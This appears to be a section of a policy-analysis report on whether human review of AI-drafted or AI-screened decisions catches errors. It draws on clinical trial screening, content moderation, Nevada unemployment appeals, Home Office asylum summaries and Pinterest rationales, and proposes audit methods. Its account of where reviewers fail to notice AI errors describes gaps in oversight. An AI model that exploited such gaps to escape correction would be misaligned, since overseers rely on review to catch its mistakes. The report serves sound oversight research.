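Mass General Brigham's *AI Screening for Heart Failure Clinical Trial Speeds Up Enrollment, Study Finds* describes the randomised trial, which combined AI screening with staff review and covered 4,476 patients. For one group, staff read the charts themselves. For the other, RECTIFIER assessed the notes first, and staff then gave the charts it had marked eligible a "short and rapid review" for any remaining problems. In the time allowed, the process with AI found 458 eligible patients and the manual process found 284. Journal for Clinical Studies' *AI-Assisted Screening Tool Speeds Trial Eligibility Determination* gives these as 20.4 and 12.7 percent of each group. Callers who did not know which process had selected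 a patient then invited the eligible patients to join. Thirty-five enrolled from the AI group and 19 from the manual group.

The enrolment result is a real gain for a hospital short of trial participants. It is also fairly solid, because assignment was random and the callers did not know who was in which group. Replication would still be useful, since three of the researchers had recently acquired shares in the company AIwithCare.

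The trial counted patients found and patients enrolled, so it does not show that the staff caught the tool's errors. Staff who approved every chart without reading it would have reported at least as many eligible patients as careful staff, and done so faster. Enrolment is only a weak check on this, because a patient can be willing to join a trial and still be unsuitable for it. About 7.6 percent of the eligible patients in the AI group joined, compared with 6.7 percent in the manual group, so the additional patients in the AI group were apparently no less willing.

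The procedure also prevented reviewers from catching some errors. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients, 200 of them eligible, the error rates from the validation imply that the tool would overlook 15 eligible patients and wrongly mark 49 others as eligible. Staff would open only the 234 charts marked eligible, 185 of them correctly, and would never see the 15 that the tool overlooked. Even a perfect reviewer would therefore catch only 49 of the 64 errors, or about 77 percent.

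The number of the 49 wrong patients that a real reviewer would catch depends on the quality of a short review. If the staff read these charts as well as they did in the validation, and their mistakes were independent of the tool's, they would remove 41 of the 49 wrong patients and also 18 of the 185 right ones. That would make the review worthwhile, but a rapid review is likely to be less accurate than a full one, and an ambiguous note could mislead a person and GPT-4 in the same way. To find out, the researchers would have had to count how many charts the staff rejected and have a specialist check those decisions.

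The hospital group describes staff looking at patient charts but mentions no written reasons or citations. The trial therefore can't show whether RAG rationales help reviewers, even though it used a RAG system. The consequences were also milder than those of a benefits decision, because a patient the tool overlooks loses a chance to join a study but still receives ordinary care. If an agency copied the design and had officials check only the claims its system proposed to grant, every wrong refusal would go out unread. Checking only the refusals would protect Ms. Doyle better.

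A 2026 trial by Parikh and colleagues, the subject of Oncology News' *Human–AI collaboration improves accuracy of oncology clinical trial pre-screening*, measured reviewers' accuracy. Reviewers extracted information from the past records of 355 patients with lung or colorectal cancer, some with a language model's help and some without. They were 76.5 percent accurate with the model and 71.1 percent accurate without it. A chart took between 37 and 38 minutes either way. For some kinds of information, the reviewers' tendency to trust the model limited the benefit. Because the trial compared AI with no AI, it did not test whether reasons would have reduced or increased that tendency. But it suggests that AI can make reviewers more accurate when they take as long with it as without it. RECTIFIER's trial did not test whether AI also improves accuracy when reviewers look only briefly.

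### Content moderators and planted errors

Calabrese and colleagues ran a test with 25 experienced moderators at Snapchat and planted errors in it, much as Yin and colleagues recommend. Each moderator judged 2,400 posts, 800 in each of three settings. In one setting they saw only the post. In another they also saw the text of the policy rule that the post supposedly broke, which the researchers call a generic explanation. In the third they saw a structured explanation, which marked and labelled the relevant words in the post. If a post called immigrants parasites, for instance, the explanation would mark "immigrants" as the target and "are parasites" as a dehumanising comparison.

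The researchers took these explanations from a public collection of posts that people had annotated, rather than generating them with an AI system, because the best model then available would have made too many mistakes for a fair test. They then added mistakes deliberately. One post in ten broke no rule, but its explanation treated it as a violation. Another one in ten broke a rule but came with the wrong explanation. The researchers edited the wrong explanations to make them believable, since obvious mistakes might have led the moderators to ignore all the explanations.

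Moderators took 18.14 seconds per post on average, and structured explanations, which marked words in the post, cut that by 1.34 seconds, or 7.4 percent. Over 800 posts, that saves about 18 minutes. Generic explanations made no difference. With structured explanations, 36 percent of the moderators became significantly faster, 52 percent did not change and 12 percent became slower. All those who slowed down had begun the experiment with structured explanations, so they may have been getting used to unfamiliar posts.

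Neither kind of explanation significantly changed accuracy, whether overall, on posts that broke no rule, or on posts with wrong explanations. Each setting produced about 2,000 judgements on harmless posts, which should have been enough to detect a change of more than about three percentage points if the judgements were independent. The losses from written reasons among laypeople judging skin images and from highlighting among students were both larger. The moderators seem to have become faster without getting worse at spotting errors.

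The result is somewhat less certain than it sounds, because the answer key came from online annotators, and Snapchat would normally treat its own moderators as the better judges. Some of the moderators' "errors" may have been the annotators' mistakes, which would make a real change harder to detect.

Explanations may have done so little harm here for several reasons. The moderators knew the policy well, and none was a new recruit. Posts were short enough to read in full, so the moderators didn't have to rely on the marked words. The explanations made no argument and only labelled words the moderators were already reading. The researchers had told the moderators to judge the post and not the explanation. About a fifth of the posts had something wrong with them, which gave the moderators reason to stay suspicious, and some complained about the mistakes.

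Like the moderators, an official reviewing benefit decisions has the advantage of experience, but the official works with a file of about 55 pages. Highlighting in a file that long directs the official to some pages and away from others, and the moderators' results do not show how this affects the review.

The moderators' answers to a survey afterwards suggest that experienced reviewers may not read the rules a system cites. When the explanations were generic, essentially quoting the rule, 80 percent of the moderators looked at the text only when in doubt and 12 percent ignored it. People who apply a rule every day have little reason to reread it. An official who has handled hundreds of missed assessments may likewise see "Rule 14(2)" in Ms. Doyle's refusal, not open it, and so miss the words "of discharge". By contrast, 60 percent of the moderators used the marked words consistently, and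 84 percent preferred them. If a system marked "within 14 days of discharge" in the rule and the discharge date in the hospital's letter, an experienced official might well look at both, but the system would first have to find the passages that its own draft overlooked.

### Experts who adopt the AI's reasons

In *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin studied professionals making decisions that have no single right answer. They recruited 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect. Each analysed a dataset with an AI coding agent and recommended whether to roll out a policy or discontinue it. At four points in the analysis, and again for the final recommendation, two options were defensible. A coin flip determined which one the agent would favour, and the agent made the best honest case for it. Participants did not know about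 the coin flip.

On the four analytical choices, participants chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected by chance. More than half afterwards rated the final recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When the researchers asked them to justify their choices, 77 percent repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and only 15 percent mentioned the agent.

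Because both options were defensible, following the agent was not an error, so the experiment can't measure how well reviewers detect errors. It is more informative about the records reviewers leave. The ICO's draft guidance advises organisations to document what a reviewer did, so an agency might ask officials to write a few lines on why they approved a draft. If officials behave like these analysts, their notes will often restate the draft. A note such as "Hospital stay reported late, Rule 14(2)" could come from an official who had read Ms. Doyle's whole file and misread the rule, or from one who had read only the refusal. A log of the documents each official opened would help to tell these officials apart, and planted errors would show how often each kind catches a mistake.

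## Systems in use: unemployment appeals, asylum casework and other records

If an agency doesn't plant errors to test its officials or log which documents they open, it has to judge their reviews from ordinary records of how long cases take, what staff and claimants complain about, and the results of later checks. Public records of this kind exist for unemployment appeals in Nevada and asylum casework in the UK.

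### Unemployment appeals in Nevada

Nevada's system is much like the one at Ms. Doyle's agency. When someone appeals a decision about unemployment benefits, a state employee called a referee holds a hearing, takes evidence from all sides, and issues a written ruling within 30 days. Under the new process, a RAG tool run by Google reads the hearing record and the documents, looks up the relevant state law and past cases, and drafts the ruling, which the referee must then approve.

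State officials approved the Google contract in August 2024, but the tool's introduction was delayed because it was less accurate than they wanted. In 2026, The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical* reported that the state's employment agency would start using it within weeks, at a total cost of $2.6 million. The agency had been testing the tool on old appeals. In some tests it cited the wrong Nevada law, and in others it did not take in all the documents. The agency's director, Christopher Sewell, said both faults had been fixed, and that teaching the tool to make accurate rulings "is taking a lot longer than we thought".

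A referee could catch the first fault by opening the cited law or by knowing unemployment law well. The second, like Ms. Doyle's discharge letter, would not show in the draft. But Nevada's referees have an advantage over the official in her case because they hear the witnesses before they see a draft. They may remember a document discussed at the hearing, and they have probably formed their own view of the case. In the skin-image study, physicians who made their own diagnosis first seemed to defer less to the AI. The referees' advantage will shrink if they hold many other hearings before the draft arrives.

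The contract required a 90 percent success rate, measured by how often state workers judged the tool's decision correct. Officials want the true rate to be a bit higher. At exactly 90 percent, a referee improves on the tool only if the error detection rate is more than nine times the harmful override rate.

That figure is hard to interpret without knowing how the workers marked the drafts. A ruling that reached the right outcome under the wrong law might count as a success or a failure. Workers who read the draft before deciding whether it was right could also miss the same errors that a referee would. The referees' original rulings in the old appeals would make a more independent answer key, although some of those will have been wrong too. The figure's precision depends on the number of test cases. If the state had tested 100 appeals and found 90 correct, the true rate could plausibly be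 anywhere from 83 to 94 percent. A single success rate also doesn't separate eligible people whom the tool would have refused from ineligible people whom it would have paid.

### Nevada's claim of faster decisions

A year before these reports, Nevada's Department of Employment, Training and Rehabilitation had described the project as a success in *Transforming Public Service*, its entry for a 2025 technology award. The entry says that decisions that used to take days or weeks "can now be prepared for final review in minutes", and that response times have fallen by "up to 75%".

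The tool was not yet handling live appeals, so the figure may come from tests, though the entry does not present it that way. It lists faster decisions among the project's effects and says that eligible Nevadans now get their benefits sooner. It also credits the project with helping the agency exceed federal timeliness benchmarks. But according to The Nevada Independent, a large backlog of appeals from the pandemic had since subsided, which would have improved timeliness without any AI.

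The 75 percent figure is also hard to reconcile with the state's other numbers. Going from days to minutes would cut the time by well over 90 percent. Officials told The Nevada Independent that the tool could produce a ruling in five minutes and that human review could add 10 to 30 minutes, for a total of 15 to 35. Without AI, an appeal takes from 10 minutes to several hours. A 75 percent saving would therefore require an appeal that used to take 60 to 140 minutes, and the simplest appeals would take longer than before.

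State senator Skip Daly doubted the efficiency claims for this reason. He also expected referees to check less over time: "You get used to it, and then you get comfortable with it." Junggab Son, a computer scientist at the University of Nevada, Las Vegas, warned that reviewers could trust the tool's decisions too much. Counts of the drafts that referees change and of the signed rulings that later fail on appeal would help to test these predictions, but neither the award entry nor the newspaper gives them.

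### The Home Office's pilots

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, uses two AI tools in asylum cases. Asylum Policy Search is a retrieval system that answers a caseworker's question by finding and summarising the government's notes on conditions in the claimant's country. Asylum Case Summarisation condenses the transcript of the claimant's interview, which can exceed 50 pages. It is not RAG because it doesn't search a collection of documents.

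Neither tool drafts a decision, so a caseworker has nothing to override. An error does harm if the caseworker believes it and uses it in their own decision. If Ms. Doyle's agency used a tool like Case Summarisation, the danger would be that its summary of her appeal left out her discharge date.

The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes pilots of both tools in 2024.

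| | Case Summarisation | Policy Search |
|---|---|---|
| Period | May–June and September–October | October–December |
| Caseworkers with the tool | 60, then 45 | 50 |
| Caseworkers without it | 15 in each phase | 30 |
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Survey responses used | 26 | 39 |
| Doubts about accuracy | 23% not fully confident | 5% not confident |

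The Home Office chose offices based on availability rather than to form a representative sample, and caseworkers logged their own cases. The survey percentages are also less reliable than they seem because the samples were small. The 23 percent who were not fully confident in the summaries were six people, and the 5 percent who were not confident in Policy Search were two.

Before caseworkers saw any summaries, technical specialists read every one and removed the 9 percent they found to be inaccurate or missing information. The pilot therefore gives an estimate of how often the tool made mistakes, but it could not show whether caseworkers would have caught them. The evaluation's finding that the tool had no apparent effect on the quality of decisions likewise applies to summaries the specialists had already checked.

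That finding has other weaknesses. Assessors reviewed a sample of decisions, and similar proportions passed with and without the tool, but the evaluation gives neither the proportions nor the number of decisions. The assessors' reliability is also in doubt. Senior caseworkers are supposed to check their work. *An inspection of asylum casework* (Tuckett, 2026), the report of the independent inspector of borders and immigration, states that only 38 percent of these checks on decision assessments were satisfactory in the year to October 2025. The rate was even lower the year before, when both Case Summarisation pilots took place. If assessors often misjudge decisions, their results could easily hide a real difference between decisions made with and without the tool.

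The Home Office also asked caseworkers whether the tools had influenced them, and none of the 11 interviewed about Case Summarisation thought so. Such answers are weak evidence, because the causal-inference specialists who worked with an AI agent usually adopted its choices and arguments but rarely mentioned the agent when they explained their choices.

The designers left references to the transcript out of the summaries to keep the pilot simple, and some caseworkers said that they saved little time as a result. A caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search the whole transcript for its source. Policy Search did give references, and users reported that it supplied enough information and references for 82 percent of queries. But users can judge an answer's completeness only from what they already know, so an important note that the search missed would not lower that score.

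### What checks found after the rollout

All asylum caseworkers had Policy Search from July 2025, and Case Summarisation became operational on 27 April 2026. A week earlier, the minister then responsible still gave the error rate for summaries as 9 percent, the figure from the 2024 pilot, in a written answer to Parliament (Norris, 2026, *Asylum*).

The Open Rights Group, a digital rights organisation that wants the Home Office to suspend both tools, spent six months collecting newer figures through parliamentary questions and freedom of information requests. The Electronic Immigration Network's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools* reports the results. Between April and July 2026, Home Office specialists checked 203 summaries, and 22 percent failed. They examined 56 at a second stage, and 30 failed.

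*The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026) reports that of 203 summaries, 139 passed the first stage and 45 failed, which leaves 19 unexplained. Failed or flagged summaries go on to a second stage, where 30 failed. Counting only those 30, the failure rate is 15 percent. If the specialists chose the 203 summaries at random, the true rate on that count is probably between 11 and 20 percent.

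Both rates are higher than the pilot's 9 percent, but the specialists applied a different test. In the pilot, they removed summaries that were inaccurate or missing information. Now a summary fails if it is not useful for getting to know the case, or if it scores 2 or below for factual consistency. Specialists also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts, but a low relevance score cannot fail a summary. A summary of Ms. Doyle's appeal that omitted her discharge date could therefore pass if the specialist found it consistent and useful overall. The newer test seems more lenient about omissions, so the true rise in errors could be larger than the difference between these rates and the pilot's.

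Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* emphasises that the specialists checked just 0.3 percent of all summaries. The Home Office has not disclosed how many summaries the tool wrote, so this figure is based on an average of about 17,500 cases a month, or 70,000 over four months. The percentage is doubtful because Tuckett puts the whole queue of undecided cases at about 58,500 in October 2025. The 70,000 probably includes many cases counted more than once or cases that had no summary.

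A random sample of 203 summaries gives a usable failure rate, whatever percentage of the total it is. The greater risk comes from the summaries outside the sample. In the pilot, a specialist read each summary before a caseworker could rely on it, but in routine use the caseworker is usually the only person who might notice a mistake.

Caseworkers can report problems to an email inbox, which received seven reports in four months, according to Illingworth. If the tool wrote 10,000 summaries in that time, far fewer than the campaigners' estimate, and 15 percent were bad, caseworkers reported fewer than one in 200 of the 1,500 bad summaries. They may have noticed many more and relied on the transcript instead of reporting them, so this figure doesn't measure how many errors they detected. But an agency that counted only the reports would conclude that its tool made almost no errors.

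Even less is known about Policy Search, the tool that uses retrieval. In April, Norris told Parliament that specialists were still testing it, though caseworkers had no standard operating procedure for it. The next minister, Anna Turley, confirmed that testing had stopped by August. The Open Rights Group found no quality check on the text the tool generates. A briefing by Alsherif and Deen (2026) recommends that the government's advisory group on country information look at such summaries. In October, a Home Office spokesperson told WIRED that the department regularly monitors both tools and will publish new evaluations, according to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026).

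### The dispute over who decides

The campaigners also obtained legal advice, which Open Rights Group published in March 2026 as *Legal Opinion on AI tools in the asylum process*. According to the group's account of the opinion, the Home Office is probably acting unlawfully by not following the government's own guidance on AI, and it may breach data protection law if claimants cannot correct inaccurate summaries. The Electronic Immigration Network reports a further concern in the opinion, that decisions could rest on "material errors of fact" because no safeguard requires caseworkers to compare a summary with the original. A campaigning organisation commissioned the advice, and no court has ruled on its conclusions.

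The government responds that people make the decisions. Norris told Parliament on 28 April that caseworkers must read all the evidence before they decide a claim, and that quality checks cover whether they considered every document that supports it. The spokesperson who replied to WIRED also said nobody can use the tools in isolation.

That rule is a strong answer if caseworkers follow it, because someone who has read the whole transcript can spot an error in the summary. But the UK's test of meaningful involvement depends on what the official considers, so the strength of the answer depends on how closely caseworkers read. Illingworth doubts that they read as closely as before, because the 23 minutes the pilot saved had been spent on the transcript. On this view, the tool saves time only to the extent that caseworkers use the summary in place of the transcript.

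The pilot's figures don't show whether caseworkers who had a summary still read the whole transcript. A saving of 23 minutes, or 32 percent, implies that they spent about 72 minutes on a transcript without a summary and 49 minutes with one. For a 50-page transcript, 49 minutes is about a minute per page, which is enough to read all of it. People may also read faster once they know what a case is about, and caseworkers told the Home Office that they used the summaries as a refresher. But a reader who has a summary may skim pages that seem unimportant, and those are the pages where a fact missing from the summary would be. A test using summaries with facts deliberately left out would show whether this happens.

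The caseworkers' working conditions make careful reading less likely. Tuckett reports that the Home Office raised its productivity targets in July 2025, when none of the main asylum offices was meeting its quality target. About 84 percent of the caseworkers who answered the inspectors' survey believed senior managers put quantity before quality. In one year, 42 percent of caseworkers left, typically after about 11 months in the job. In 2023, the Home Office recruited more than 800 people without testing them for the skills the work requires, such as analysing evidence. The inspector does not blame AI for any of this, and much of it began before the tools arrived. But the government's defence relies on trained people having time to read, and the inspector found that many had neither adequate training nor enough time.

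Claimants know what they said, so they could catch some of the errors. They are allowed to correct the record of their interview, but according to Illingworth they cannot see the summary, and Turley has confirmed that the Home Office does not specifically tell them it used AI. Ms. Doyle, by contrast, would receive the draft's reasoning in her refusal and could challenge it.

The tools haven't visibly made the system faster either. According to the Electronic Immigration Network, the Open Rights Group calculated that the Home Office made about 42 percent fewer initial decisions per month after April 2026 than in the same period of 2025, and that the average wait between interview and decision grew by 29 percent. These figures show that time saved in a pilot is a poor predictor of how many decisions an agency will make. They don't show that the tools slowed anyone down, because staff losses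 or a change in the mix of cases could explain them.

### What Pinterest's 92.2 percent measures

Pinterest, the image-sharing platform, uses a model that reads images and text to look for low-quality posts. Gao, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *PINSIEVE* that 92.2 percent of a sample of the model's written rationales were "judged faithful", a figure that appears to address the question of faithfulness directly.

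Pinterest uses rationales only to train the model that scores posts, so human reviewers never see them. A second model, called the teacher, receives a post and the label a human reviewer has already given it, then writes reasons that have to agree with that label. The first model learns from the labels and reasons together. In daily use, it gives each doubtful post a score. Posts below a threshold pass automatically, and the rest go to people. In tests, training with rationales somewhat raised the share of posts the model could pass automatically, from 42.9 to 46.9 percent, and the model missed slightly fewer bad posts.

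The teacher writes its reasons to fit a given answer, so this is post-rationalization by design. "Faithful" here seems to mean that a rationale fits the label and refers only to things visible in the post. That is closer to what makes a citation correct. Pinterest reports no causal test of the rationales. The judgements came from spot checks, but the paper does not give the sample size or specify whether people or Pinterest's AI agent for reviewing rationales made them. An agency could not cite the 92.2 percent as evidence that a model's reasons reflect its decisions.

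The other 7.8 percent of rationales were weak, and in 44.4 percent of these, the human label seemed to be wrong. When given a wrong label to justify, the model had apparently written an unconvincing rationale, which exposed the mistake. But the spot checks could not show how many wrong labels came with convincing rationales.

### Errors that nobody noticed

Overrides, complaints and appeals all begin with someone noticing a problem. If the official signs an incorrect refusal and Ms. Doyle accepts it, the agency's records will show a quick review, no override and no appeal, just as they would for a correct one.

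Wrong decisions in a person's favour are even less likely to surface, because someone who has received asylum has no reason to appeal. In the late summer of 2025, a Home Office team examined 47 of 348 decisions to grant asylum. It found that 37, or 79 percent, contained too little evidence to support a decision and were therefore likely to be incorrect, according to Tuckett. The inspector calls this a limited exercise and does not connect its findings with the AI tools. Some of the 37 people may have qualified for asylum on evidence that their caseworkers failed to collect.

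Pinterest has a method for estimating what its reviewers never see. It audits some of the posts that pass automatically and records the chance that each post had of being picked. Gao and colleagues then count each bad post they find as standing for others like it. An agency could do the same with the drafts its officials approve. If *W* is the set of audited approvals that turn out to be wrong, and *qᵢ* is the chance that case *i* had of being audited, the estimated number of missed errors is

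$$\hat{M} = \sum_{i \in W} \frac{1}{q_i}$$

With *C* errors that officials caught, the error detection rate is then about *C*/(*C* + *M̂*).

Suppose that Ms. Doyle's agency issues 10,000 drafts. Officials change 600 of them, and a later check finds that 400 changes were right and 200 were wrong. The agency audits a random tenth of the 9,400 approved drafts and finds 30 errors, which suggests that officials missed about 300 errors in all. They caught 400, so their detection rate was about 57 percent. They also wrongly changed 200 of about 9,300 correct drafts, a harmful override rate of about 2 percent. Review raised accuracy from about 93 to 95 percent, which the agency could not have learned from the 600 overrides alone.

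The audit has to be fairly large. With 30 errors found, the true detection rate is probably between 48 and 66 percent. If the agency had issued only 1,000 drafts and found 3 errors by auditing a tenth of the approvals, the range would be roughly 30 to 90 percent, too wide to be of much use.

The auditors also have to decide each case from the full file before seeing the draft, or they may miss what the official missed. They need to count omissions as errors, which the Home Office's marking form does not reliably do. Even then, they would not learn of a document that never reached the file.

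### Figures an agency would need to publish

Agencies have been most willing to give figures for time savings and overall accuracy. To let outsiders judge whether review works, an agency would also need to publish the following.

| Figure | What outsiders could learn from it |
|---|---|
| Drafts issued and drafts changed, with grants and refusals listed separately | How often officials depart from the system, and in whose favour |
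| Results of a random audit of approved and changed drafts | The error detection rate and the harmful override rate |
| The audit's sample size, marking rules and auditors | How far to trust those rates |
| The share of planted errors that officials caught, by type | Whether they notice missing documents as well as wrong citations |
| Minutes spent per case and source documents opened | Whether officials had time to check the draft and used it |
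| Appeals made and won, with and without the system | How many wrong refusals claimants noticed and pursued |

Most of these figures take little work to collect once an agency has set up its software to record them, but the audit takes many hours. If three people each spent 14 minutes checking each of the 940 approved drafts, the time the Los Angeles court files took, the audit would need about 660 hours. That is nearly as long as officials would need to spend four minutes on each of the 10,000 drafts. Using one auditor per file would cut the audit to about 220 hours but make the answer key less reliable.
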